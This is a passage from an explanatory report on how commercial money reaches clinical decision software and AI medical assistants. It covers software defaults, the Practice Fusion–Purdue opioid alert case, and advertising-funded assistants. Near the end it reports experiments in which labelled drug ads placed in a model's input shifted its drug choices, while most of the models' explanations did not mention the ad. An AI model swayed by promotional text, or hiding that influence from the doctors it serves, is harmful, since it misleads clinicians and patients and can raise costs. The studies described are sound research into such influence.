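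Software that treats weak recommendations as instructions adds the most force to the advice that is most open to bias. When the evidence is strong and the benefit large, panel members have little room to disagree. Weak recommendations depend more on their judgement, so industry ties have the most scope to influence them.

Disagreement within a guideline panel is even more easily lost in software. A recommendation that passed ten to eight can produce the same rule as one that passed unanimously. The MedGuideX developers record the population, condition, action and exceptions for each recommendation, plus the evidence grade "when available". Their list does not include votes or panel members' financial ties.

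The main checklist for machine-readable guidelines has a similar gap. In *Development of computable guidelines*, Chehab, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) went through the 18 topics of an established checklist for guideline writers and asked what each would need for use in software. They want writers to encode the strength of each recommendation, which would help with the problem the Munich team ran into. For conflicts of interest, they identified no additional requirements. They do ask for a link to the guideline body's general policy on conflicts, but a doctor could not learn from that policy which companies had paid the people who wrote a particular rule.

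Chehab and colleagues point out that each hospital now interprets guidelines separately and builds its own tools. They want guideline bodies to publish one shared version instead, which would save money and avoid many translation errors. It would also spread any bias in a guideline further, because local committees would have no reason to review the recommendation again.

### Choosing the default order

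The builder also decides what the doctor sees first on the order screen. In November 2014 the University of Pennsylvania Health System added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" to its prescription screen. If the doctor left it unchecked, the pharmacy supplied the generic version of the drug when one existed.

Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported the results for drugs for ten common conditions in *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016). Generics rose from 75% to more than 98% of prescriptions, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Doctors could still get the brand by ticking the box, and did so 22% of the time for Synthroid, a thyroid drug. The design of a default matters a good deal, since an earlier change that just hid brand names behind an extra tab had raised generic prescribing by only 5.4 percentage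 points.

Switching to a generic is an easy case, because doctors have already decided to prescribe the drug and most see little difference between the versions. Defaults also affect decisions that involve more judgement. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reviewed nine changes to hospital defaults, all of which shifted ordering in the intended direction, although several of the studies were at serious risk of bias. One hospital made a platelet count the default after a blood transfusion, and the share of patients who had one ordered rose from 7% to 59.4%. When the researchers reversed the default, the share fell back to 7.5%, which is strong evidence that the default caused the rise.

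Doctors may not notice a bias that reaches them through a software default. *Surgeons' Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* reports interviews with 16 surgeons after the default in their hospital's software was cut from 30 doses to 12. None knew about the change, yet ten had written at least one prescription for 12 doses, and some of those ten wrongly believed they had not. Some surgeons said they took the default as a sign of what was appropriate. If a default reflects a panel's bias, doctors may take it for ordinary good practice.

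Larger trials show smaller effects. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, which covered 21,331 prescriptions at 36 clinics and emergency departments, a default of ten tablets raised the share of prescriptions for ten or fewer by 7.6 percentage points. *Electronic Health Record Nudges and Health Care Quality and Outcomes* (Nguyen, Kunta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 randomised trials in primary care that tested alerts and reminders as well as defaults. Only 19 of the 48 measures of whether patients received effective care clearly improved. Most of the trials also combined the software change with something else, such as training, so those gains may not come from the software alone.

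### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A health system has 1,500 patients who qualify for a drug. A panel lowers the threshold, and the number rises to 2,000. To work out how many prescriptions the new threshold adds, multiply the extra patients by the share of eligible patients who get the drug, known as uptake:

added prescriptions = added eligible patients × uptake

If doctors read the guideline and treat 20% of eligible patients, the new threshold adds 500 × 0.20 = 100 prescriptions. If software preselects the drug and 60% of eligible patients receive it, the new threshold adds 500 × 0.60 = 300.

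| | Doctors read the guideline (20% uptake) | Software preselects the drug (60% uptake) |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold, 1,500 eligible | 300 prescriptions | 900 prescriptions |
| New threshold, 2,000 eligible | 400 prescriptions | 1,200 prescriptions |
| Added by the new threshold | 100 | 300 |

The software also adds 600 prescriptions among patients who already qualified under the old threshold. The panel's change did not cause these, and they may be a benefit if the drug was under-used. The 300 prescriptions result from the panel's decision and the default together. They do harm if people just over the new threshold gain too little from the drug to justify its cost and side effects.

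An uptake of 60% is a generous assumption. In one trial that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, prompts to start a statin raised prescribing by 5.5 percentage points. An effect of that size would raise uptake from 20% to 25.5%, and the new threshold would then add about 128 prescriptions, compared with 100 without software.

The formula also assumes that newly eligible patients are as likely to get the drug as everyone else. Doctors who read the guideline might treat only 10% of these milder cases, or 50 people. Software that preselects the drug for everyone over the threshold would remove much of that difference, so the gap between 50 and 300 could be wider than the table suggests.

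### Retrieving passages

Engineers decide what a guideline assistant searches, and some have built systems that search only guidelines. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, one version of Google's AMIE searches only for clinical practice guidelines and cites them when it draws up treatment plans. This keeps out weaker sources, but it also excludes outside criticism of the guideline panel and newer trials, and guideline bodies update their documents infrequently.

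A standard search picks the passages that best match the question. *ARCagent* (2026), a paper whose test case is chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), points out that it does not flag contradictions between authoritative sources. If a doctor asks whether an SGLT2 inhibitor would protect a patient's kidneys, the search may well return the kidney guideline that recommends it and miss another society's warning about low blood pressure. The paper's remedy is a registry of known disagreements that lets the assistant cite both sides, though someone has to decide which disagreements to record.

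An assistant that finds both passages may still miss the conflict between them. Xie and Du gave four language models pairs of rules mixed with unrelated ones, and the models found between 8% and 19% of the conflicts, with GPT-5 finding the most. The logic solver found about 90%, even though it worked from uncorrected machine translations of the rules. All four models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better, but the comparison suggests that an assistant should check for conflicts as a separate step instead of relying on the model to detect them.

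In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) instead train a model to reason along the lines of guidelines and answer from the patient's case without retrieving any documents. On a set of cancer questions, their best model scored 82.5 for accuracy and 73.5 for adherence to the guideline. The model writes out its reasoning, but several guidelines can lead to the same answer by different routes, so a doctor cannot be sure which society's advice the model used. If a panel's bias shaped the training data, the doctor has no citation to trace it through.

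### Wording the answer

The last step is the answer the doctor reads. The developer influences it through training and instructions, but nobody approves most individual answers. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, a study of four European guidelines on the colon and rectum, warns that a model can agree with a guideline and still mislead by turning a cautious suggestion into definite advice. If the evidence is poor or patients' preferences vary, a panel might write that doctors "may" offer a drug. An answer that begins "Offer the drug" would loosely agree with the guideline but leave out the panel's doubts.

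Models seem to do worst on weak recommendations. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, got 94% of American Heart Association recommendations right. Of its 158 errors, 115 were on recommendations in the association's weakest positive category.

Newer models can preserve the difference between firm and tentative recommendations. *Assessing Guideline Knowledge Alignment of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* compared how firmly two models worded 114 answers with how firmly the guidelines made the same recommendations. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.88 and DeepSeek-V4 scored 0.74, where 1 means perfect agreement. Developers can therefore measure and reduce inflated certainty. How models respond to biased retrieved text is a separate problem.

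### When software makes care fairer

Doctors apply guidelines unevenly, which often hurts patients. In 29.4% of patients in the Munich study, the anaesthetists on duty missed tests that the expert considered necessary. The software did so in 2.0%. If the guideline is sound, applying it more consistently should help the people doctors currently overlook.

*Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* (Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example. The University of Pennsylvania's health system changed the default supply of statins to 90 days, since patients who collect their tablets less often are more likely to keep taking them. The share of prescriptions for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. A general trend is an unlikely explanation, because the study used a thyroid drug with an unchanged default as a comparison.

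Before the change, Black and Hispanic patients, people on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and people in poorer areas were less likely to get the longer supply. Afterwards those gaps closed, except that Hispanic patients were still 6.9 percentage points less likely than non-Hispanic white patients to get it, down from 19.9. The researchers did not measure whether patients took more of their tablets.

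Other evidence points the same way but is weaker. *Differences in Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Roberts, Marino and colleagues, 2023) found race and sex gaps in heart disease prevention across 576 small practices, but only small and statistically insignificant gaps in those that used decision support. Practices that buy such tools may differ in other ways. *Elimination of a Threefold Racial Disparity in Aspirin Recommendation* (Wong, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool that prompts doctors to recommend low-dose aspirin to pregnant patients at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The racial gap disappeared, but the two periods compared were four years apart, and much else could have changed in between.

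Software can also work against marketing. Nguyen and colleagues include a 2009 trial by Fortuna and colleagues in which health-record prompts cut prescriptions of heavily marketed sleeping pills by about a quarter. In a 2018 trial by Tamblyn and colleagues, patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure became 1.65 times as likely to receive old, cheap diuretics and less likely to receive other drugs. In both cases, a guideline or hospital policy favoured the less profitable choice, and the software helped put it into practice.

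Reducing use seems to be harder than increasing it, however. About 55% of the trials in that review that tried to increase some action reported better results, compared with 9% of those that tried to reduce one. Only 11 trials tried to reduce an action, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, software would be better at carrying a bias towards treatment into practice than at correcting it.

Applying a recommendation consistently helps patients only if the recommendation is sound. Doctors' reluctance to use Xigris limited the effect of the 2004 sepsis guidelines that recommended it, and a preselected order in every intensive care unit might have overcome much of that reluctance. But the platelet count experiment shows that a hospital can remove a default and see ordering return to its old level. This is much faster than persuading thousands of doctors, one at a time, to abandon advice they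 have absorbed, though a hospital can correct its software only if somebody there learns that the guideline was wrong.

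## How does commercial money reach the software itself?

A drug company that wants software to favour its product can pay the firm that builds the software instead of trying to win over a guideline panel. The best-documented example is Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave its health-record system free to tens of thousands of US clinicians. In 2016 an opioid maker agreed to pay Practice Fusion nearly $1 million for an alert that both companies expected to increase opioid prescriptions. The alert did not follow the national guideline, which urged caution with these drugs.

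Most of the detail comes from two court documents of January 2020. Practice Fusion accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) as true when it settled with prosecutors, so that document is among the strongest evidence on this subject. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the formal charge, includes claims that are not among those admitted facts.

### What the opioid maker paid for

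Practice Fusion earned part of its income by creating alerts for drug companies. It began talking to an opioid maker in autumn 2013. An early idea was a tool to help doctors judge whether a patient was suitable for long-term opioids, for instance by checking for a history of substance abuse. The companies dropped that idea and developed an alert to increase opioid sales.

Both documents call the drug maker "Pharma Co. X". Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue pleaded guilty over the payments in November 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*. The company sold extended-release opioids, which work for many hours and carry a higher risk of overdose and death than immediate-release ones. By 2015 doctors had become wary of high doses, and the average dose of Purdue's leading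 product was falling.

Practice Fusion's sales team offered the alert to counter this. The team predicted that it would bring Purdue 2,777 extra patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue, a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. They kept these figures out of the written proposal. "We'll walk the client through the ROI [return on investment]," one manager wrote. Another wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study" while drawing on Purdue's commercial budget. According to the charge, Purdue's own estimates were more cautious, and the lowest was a return of $1.31 on each dollar. Purdue's three opioid brands split the bill equally.

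The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data, or $959,700 altogether. Both sides promised to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of any particular Purdue product.

The alert did not name a brand, so a hospital reviewer who searched the software for brand names would have found nothing wrong. Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so Purdue would collect most of the gain if doctors prescribed more drugs of that type.

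### How the alert departed from the guideline

Purdue's director of electronic marketing, who was not a doctor, reviewed drafts and proposed a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, expecting it to make them reconsider a patient's treatment. According to the charge, Purdue's marketing staff also influenced which guidelines the alert cited, which pain questionnaire it used, how it defined chronic pain and when it appeared. Builders make the same choices whenever they turn a guideline into software, but in this case a seller of the drug helped make them.

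The alert went live in July 2016 and had three parts. The first prompted doctors to record a pain score from zero to ten. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients who had scored four or more at least twice in three months or had been diagnosed with chronic pain. The third prompted doctors to write a treatment plan and offered a menu of options in alphabetical order. "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" was listed between non-drug treatments, such as physical therapy, and "Pain resolved".

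The guideline favored some of these options over others, so listing them alphabetically was not neutral. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had published its advice on opioids for chronic pain two weeks after the contract took effect, and people working on the alert at both companies had read it.

| CDC advice, March 2016 | The alert |
|---|---|
| Prefer non-drug treatments and non-opioid drugs for chronic pain | Listed opioids on an equal footing with both |
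| Start with immediate-release opioids | Combined immediate- and extended-release opioids in one menu option |
| Reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain | Offered them from a pain score of four out of ten |
| Give them only to patients who have taken immediate-release opioids daily for at least a week | Offered them to patients who had never taken an opioid |

The menu came partly from a *New England Journal of Medicine* article on opioid abuse, which carried a warning that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain. The companies added opioids to the article's list of treatments and left out its safeguards, such as screening patients for substance-use disorders and testing their urine.

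Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the option for extended-release opioids despite having no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs. According to the charge, a Purdue physician also signed off on the alert after reading the CDC guideline. A doctor's approval is a common safeguard for clinical software, but both doctors worked for companies that stood to profit from the alert.

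### How much difference it made

The alert appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed it in spring 2019. In its first five months it appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 clinicians. Purdue paid less than half a cent per alert, which helps explain why a drug maker might prefer software to sales representatives.

Its effect on prescribing is less certain. Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors calculated from this difference that the alerts had led to tens of thousands of extra prescriptions. That figure appears in the charge but not in the admitted facts, and neither document explains the calculation. Doctors who see many patients in pain would receive more alerts and write more opioid prescriptions, so a simple comparison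 of the two groups would exaggerate the effect.

Practice Fusion told Purdue in December 2016 that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert began. But opioid prescribing was changing across the country at the time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the alert's effect from other causes.

The same presentation included an awkward result for Purdue. Extended-release opioids had the worst record of the five types of painkiller that Practice Fusion compared, with pain scores falling in only 39% of patients. Those patients may already have had the pain that was hardest to treat, so the drugs were not necessarily the worst choice for them. The companies kept the alert running despite this result.

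According to the charge, the companies also presented a poster about the project at a public symposium. They reported that the share of treatment plans listing opioids had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%, and concluded that such alerts can help doctors follow guidelines. They did not analyse what doctors had prescribed, or mention that Purdue's marketers had paid for the alert and helped design it.

### How the scheme came to light

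Several people inside the two companies saw the problem. In April 2014 a Practice Fusion employee received a warning that letting sponsors' money influence clinical decisions had "legal implications". In May 2016 a colleague complained that Purdue kept returning to "Rx lift", or increased prescriptions, as the main aim. A Purdue lawyer who attended the December 2016 presentation noted that the alert lacked a proper legal review and considered pausing the alert. The documents Practice Fusion then supplied for the review did not explain the alert's commercial purpose, and the alert stayed in place for more than two years.

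The outside investigation began with an unrelated death. Seven Days reported that Annette Monachelli, a Vermont innkeeper, died of a brain haemorrhage in 2013 after months of headaches. Her husband sued her doctor, and the records showed that the doctor had ordered a brain scan that was never done. The clinic had federal liability protection, so a federal prosecutor, Owen Foster, had to defend it. Foster suspected that the clinic's record software, made by eClinicalWorks, had failed to pass on the order.

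Foster's office then investigated eClinicalWorks, which paid $155 million in 2017 to settle civil claims without admitting wrongdoing. A second software company, Greenway Health, settled for $57 million in 2019. The investigators used what they had learned to look for similar faults at other vendors, and they found the opioid deal during a civil inquiry into Practice Fusion. Foster's team acknowledged that they might never have found it without the Monachelli case.

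No hospital committee or medical society exposed the alert in this account. Doctors could see the menu but not the emails and forecasts that explained it, and a list of common pain treatments would not have seemed suspicious to many of them.

### The law behind the case

The prosecution relied on the Anti-Kickback Statute. This US law makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully offer, pay, ask for or accept anything of value in return for recommending or arranging the purchase of goods that a federal health programme may pay for. The law applied to the alert because, according to the charge, Medicare and Medicaid paid for a substantial share of the opioid prescriptions.

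Under this law the offence is exchanging money for a recommendation, so prosecutors do not have to show that the recommendation was medically wrong or injured a patient. They do have to show intent, which is often harder. Practice Fusion's staff had put their intent in writing, but a more careful company might leave no written evidence.

Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* lists a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of the nearly $1 million the company had received, and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. This was the first criminal case against a health-record vendor.

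The civil settlement also covered claims that Practice Fusion had cheated to get its software certified and had taken kickbacks for 13 other alerts. The government alleged that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for showing them and, in some cases, written the text. No court has ruled on the other 13 alerts, and Practice Fusion's admissions cover only the opioid one. If the allegations are true, the Purdue deal was part of the company's normal business.

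Practice Fusion avoided a trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back charges while a company meets conditions. The agreement required an independent organisation to approve every sponsored alert before the company could use it. Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had denied the overseer adequate access to information and witnesses, left some of its expenses unpaid and failed to replace it after it resigned. Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement but settled the dispute in March 2022 by paying $200,000 and accepting an 11-week extension of the agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*. An overseer that relies on the company for access and payment may struggle, even with the backing of a criminal court.

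Purdue's case took longer. In April 2026, a federal court ordered the company to pay more than $5 billion in criminal penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. Most of the conduct, including misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration and paying doctors to prescribe, did not involve software.

### Who pays for today's assistants

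The warning that circulated inside Practice Fusion in 2014 distinguished sponsoring a clinical alert from displaying a banner that might influence prescribing. OpenEvidence, today's largest free assistant, does the second. It sells advertising to drug and device makers and is free for verified clinicians and students in the United States and Canada. Its income depends on companies that want to reach prescribers and on having enough prescribers who use it.

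Doximity, a professional network for US doctors that offers its own free AI assistant, also earns much of its money from drug makers. In its annual report for the year to March 2025, it gave its revenue as $570.4 million, most of it from drug makers and health systems that pay to market to its members or recruit them. The total covers the whole network, so it does not show how much the assistant earns.

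UpToDate, an older reference work published by Wolters Kluwer, is sold by subscription instead. Wolters Kluwer says more than three million health workers use it, and Martyniuk and McNeil's *OpenEvidence* gives the price as $579 a year. UpToDate has to persuade doctors and hospitals that its content is worth paying for, so it has a reason to protect its reputation and none to please advertisers. Industry may still have some influence, because the specialists who write the articles may have ties of their own. UpToDate lists its authors and their declared interests, whereas answers from OpenEvidence have no named author.

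The price of a licence also excludes some clinicians. A hospital can spread the cost over its staff, but a nurse practitioner in a small rural clinic may have to pay personally or do without.

Licensing also creates dependence between the assistants and the bodies that produce medical knowledge. OpenEvidence has agreements with the JAMA Network and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It also licenses content from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a group of US cancer centres that writes widely used guidelines, and from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO). Its agreement with the publisher Wiley covers Cochrane's systematic reviews.

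OpenEvidence needs this content because it would be much less useful to cancer specialists without the leading guidelines. The content owners gain readers and, where the licence carries a fee, income. If that income becomes important to a society, the society will find it harder to criticise the tool or withdraw from it. OpenEvidence also helps update some guidelines, which makes the two sides more dependent on each other.

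Licence fees raise a further problem when the licensor writes guidelines about drugs. NCCN recommends cancer treatments, and the companies that make them are the kind that advertise to doctors. If OpenEvidence pays licence fees out of advertising income, drug companies' money reaches a guideline body indirectly. NCCN's panel members would not have to declare it, because they did not receive it themselves. This would be an organisational conflict of interest, but a weak one, since the drug companies do not decide which bodies receive the money.

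Licensing may also affect the answers by changing what the assistant can search. Martyniuk and McNeil asked for cervical screening guidelines and found that 12 of the 13 sources OpenEvidence cited were American, compared with 50 of UpToDate's 74. They attributed OpenEvidence's reliance on American sources to its assumption that users practise in the United States. This comparison covers a single question and does not show that licences caused the difference, but it illustrates how the sources in a collection could affect what the assistant says even if nobody pays for a particular answer.

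Some societies have built their own assistants, including ASCO, which developed one with Google Cloud, and the European Society for Medical Oncology. A society that runs its own tool needs no advertisers and decides which documents the tool searches. It still depends on a technology company for the underlying model and on its own funders, which for many guideline organisations include industry. A tool limited to one society's guidelines also leaves out advice from other societies.

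### Advertisements beside the answers

OpenEvidence says that advertisers cannot influence its answers. In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) describes an "impenetrable separation" between the two and states that the system producing answers is completely unconnected to the system displaying advertisements. It promises to mark advertisements clearly and bars those for tobacco, alcohol, gambling, and products it considers ineffective or dangerous.

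OpenEvidence's promise that advertisers do not influence its answers is a clear commitment, and if the company broke it, doctors, publishers and prosecutors would all have reason to act. But the promise is the company's own description of its system. The policy does not provide for an outside audit, and OpenEvidence can change it at any time. The accepted formats include "contextual" advertising, which matches ads to what the reader is looking at, and "native" advertising, which imitates the surrounding content. To match an ad to a question, the advertising system must receive some information about the question. That does not contradict the promise, which concerns advertisers' influence on answers.

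Singh and Mello raised concerns in JAMA in June 2026 that such tools can choose an advertisement based on the doctor's query and then show it beside the answer. JAMA published this criticism despite its licensing deal with OpenEvidence.

Matching advertisements to doctors' queries lets advertisers reach them when they are more likely to be choosing a drug. An advertisement for a diabetes drug in a printed journal reaches every subscriber, most of whom are not choosing a diabetes drug when they see it. A doctor who types a question about a patient whose blood sugar remains high on metformin is probably about to choose one. According to the charge in the Practice Fusion case, Purdue's marketers liked the opioid alert because it put them, in effect, in the examination room. An advertisement matched to a query gives advertisers similar access legally.

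An advertisement placed next to the answer could gain some of the answer's authority. In a commentary on the JAMA article, EBSCO points out that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises against selling advertisements to run beside editorial content on the same product. JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* both belong to that committee, but its advice is for journals and does not bind a company that licenses their articles. EBSCO also objects to doctors earning continuing-education credits on some of the same tools, because the medical profession spent years trying to keep drug marketing out of doctors' education.

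EBSCO sells DynaMed, a subscription product that competes with OpenEvidence, and its commentary ends by urging doctors to avoid tools that carry drug advertisements. This commercial interest is a reason to check EBSCO's claims, but it doesn't weaken the editors' advice that EBSCO quotes.

The main defence of advertising is that it widens access. OpenEvidence says that advertising lets it offer the same service to doctors at large, wealthy hospitals and at small practices. This is a serious argument, since many of its users would probably not have bought a subscription. If the alternative is a general chatbot, an out-of-date textbook or no search at all, patients may be better off when their doctors use a tool that carries advertising. Doctors can also recognise a labelled advertisement and discount it, which was much harder with an opioid option built into the patient's record.

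The service is free to doctors, but drug makers buy advertising on it because they expect it to increase sales, and patients, insurers and taxpayers pay for the extra prescriptions. Some of those prescriptions will be appropriate, since an advertisement can remind a doctor of a good drug. Others will replace a cheaper drug that works as well. The access argument would be stronger if OpenEvidence or an independent researcher showed that advertising on the platform did not shift prescribing towards costlier drugs, though drug makers would then have less reason to advertise there.

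The defence also does not show that companies have to match advertisements to the question. A company could sell general advertisements, show them away from treatment answers, or leave them out when a doctor asks which drug to use. Each change would probably reduce its income, and a hospital or public body that wanted the safer version might have to make up the difference.

### Known practices and possible ones

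Purdue, a drug maker, paid the software company Practice Fusion to change what doctors saw, and Practice Fusion knew why. Purdue's guilty plea and Practice Fusion's admissions put this beyond reasonable dispute. The funding of today's assistants is also mostly documented. OpenEvidence acknowledges that advertising pays for its service, and Doximity reports its revenue to investors.

Critics of these assistants have pointed to incentives and layout but have not identified an answer that an advertiser changed. EBSCO, which has a strong commercial reason to publicise such a case, does not mention one. There is therefore no good basis for claiming that advertisers can pay to change OpenEvidence's answers.

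The lack of a known case is not strong evidence that the answers are free of commercial influence. The opioid alert was visible to 97,000 clinicians in its first five months, and prosecutors found the deal behind it only because they had access to the company's records. Changes to a guideline assistant would be harder to notice. When Martyniuk and McNeil repeated their screening question a month later, the answer came with 23 references instead of 13. Because answers already vary this much for ordinary reasons, a doctor has little chance of noticing a change made for commercial ones.

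Advertising could also influence the software without breaking the company's promise. For example, product managers could put more work into clinical areas that attract advertisers, without anyone altering an answer. If an advertisement's text reached the language model, it might also affect the answer unintentionally. Shryock's *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (2026) reports a recent experiment which found that labelled drug advertisements can sway general-purpose models. If OpenEvidence's separation of its two systems works as described, it should keep advertisements from affecting answers this way.

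Companies can try to influence answers without paying the tool's owner, by using an equivalent of search-engine optimisation (making web pages rank highly) for AI systems. *Advertising and large language models* points out that this influence is easy to overlook when an answer is fluent and looks complete. An assistant that searches only medical literature is better protected against promotional websites, but a drug maker can still pay for the trials and reviews that the assistant retrieves.

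These questions will soon matter to hospitals as well as to individual doctors. On 3 December 2026 OpenEvidence announced that any US hospital or health system could connect its platform to their health records for free, as Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. Practice Fusion also offered free software inside the health record and earned money from drug companies, but it sold them influence over the clinical content, which OpenEvidence rules out. If advertisements appeared in the hospital version, doctors would see them with the patient's chart open. Unlike a single doctor, a hospital can negotiate terms, such as a ban on advertisements or access for an auditor. But a hospital that pays nothing has less bargaining power than a paying customer, and without advertisements the company would have to find the money elsewhere.

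## Do language models pass commercial bias on in their answers?

Promotional material in the text that language models read can change their answers. In controlled experiments, drug advertisements shifted which drug general-purpose models chose, and flattering reports of failed trials raised the models' ratings of the treatment. The effects were large for some models and undetectable for others. The advertising experiment left out the specialised assistants that many doctors use, so it shows that advertisements can influence a model's choice of drug, but not how often this happens in practice.

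### An advertisement before the case

Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York ran the most direct test and published it in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. In this paired test, they gave a model each of 33 physician-written clinical cases twice, once alone and once straight after a real drug advertisement, keeping the patient's details and the treatment options the same.

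Jeannot reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026) that the model had to choose one of four drugs in the main experiment. The advertisement was clearly labelled as paid, and its text described the product without asking the model to recommend it.

Researchers tested the February 2026 versions of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and analysed 258,559 responses. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The advertisement therefore moved roughly one in five of the responses that had gone to other drugs.

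In four combinations of model and case, the model always chose the drug when shown its advertisement and never chose it otherwise. Two models did this with dapagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor, for heart failure, which a cardiologist would not find odd advice.

The effect varied widely between developers. The advertisement raised the drug's share by more than 20 percentage points in all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced models in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Models can evidently resist an advertisement, but the results do not explain why some did. They also apply to particular versions, which developers replace every few months.

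In a subset of responses, the models explained their choice in their own words. Only 29.9% of these explanations mentioned the advertisement, so a doctor reading them would usually not have learned of it. The rate ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other answers. Some of this overlap would occur without the advertisement, because its arguments may include ordinary reasons for prescribing the drug. The models expressed the same confidence with and without the advertisement.

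The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly worse drugs. Omar told Shryock that the models chose among reasonable treatments, and that this could make the influence easy to miss.

The experiment simulated conversations with one advertisement and one question each. It did not measure whether the answers changed any prescription, cost or patient's health. The advertisement was also placed directly in the model's input, which is not how companies say their products work. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) surveyed the main consumer chatbots in May 2026 and found that those with advertisements kept them visibly apart from the answer. The results therefore apply most directly to a system that fails to keep advertisements separate, or to one that retrieves a document containing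 promotional text.

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in a way that fits the experiment closely. For the same user and the same question,

influence = P(product recommended, with the intervention) − P(product recommended, without it)

where P is the probability of the recommendation. In Omar's experiment the intervention is the advertisement, and the influence is about 0.126 on average. The formula measures a change from the model's usual answer. It gives no information about whether the usual answer was fair to begin with.

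### Two kinds of bias

Commercial influence can push a model towards one of several acceptable treatments, or towards a treatment that a guideline advises against. Omar and colleagues found the first effect and little sign of the second, which is the only one that the usual way of checking medical AI can detect.

The usual check on a model's clinical advice measures guideline concordance, the agreement between that advice and what a guideline recommends. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared 35 models' responses with all 142 recommendations then available from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care. A test like this can catch a model that recommends an unnecessary screening test, but not one that favors a particular drug among several that a guideline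 treats as equally good.

In an invented example, a guideline accepts drugs A, B and C for a condition and advises against drug D. An assistant answers 100 doctors who ask about similar patients.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Drug D | Guideline concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advertisement | 35 | 35 | 25 | 5 | 95% |
| Advertisement for A works | 48 | 27 | 20 | 5 | 95% |
| Advertisement for D works | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 80% |

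The maker of drug A gains 13 patients in every hundred, but the concordance score does not change, so a hospital that tested the assistant only against the guideline would conclude that advertising had no effect. The maker of drug D gains 15 in every hundred, and the score falls noticeably.

Patients affected by the bias towards A still get a suitable drug, so it is less dangerous than the opioid alert that Purdue paid for, which steered doctors away from the national guideline. But the bias still matters. Drugs that a guideline treats as equal can differ greatly in price, and one may suit a particular patient better because of other illnesses, side effects or the number of tablets. A panel that accepts three drugs usually wants the doctor and patient to choose on those grounds. An advertisement adds a reason unrelated to the patient, and over many thousands of questions its influence can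 shift a lot of spending.

### Favourite brands without an advertisement

Models can favour a product even when nobody has advertised it to them. Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University and colleagues reported this in *Nature Health* in October 2026. They invented more than 177,000 patient scenarios covering 123 pairings of a disease with an active ingredient. Each scenario specified the ingredient, so the model only had to name a product containing it. Five models (MedGemma, Llama 4, Gemini 3.1 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) gave about 880,000 answers.

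The Japan Science and Technology Agency, which funded the study, reported in *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026) that a single product took an average of 97.5% of the models' first choices, although an average of 5.5 approved products contained each ingredient. The models preferred brand-name drugs to generics. They also preferred products that were prominent in Google searches or had their own Wikipedia page, according to Wanjek's *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (2026). When the researchers told the models to favour cheap or generic products, the choices shifted somewhat but still clustered on a few products.

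The link with online prominence suggests one way marketing could influence a model, since companies spend heavily to make brands familiar and models learn from text in which those brands appear often. But the link does not prove that marketing caused the preference. A brand can also be prominent because it reached the market first, because many people take it, or because writers often use its name to mean the ingredient.

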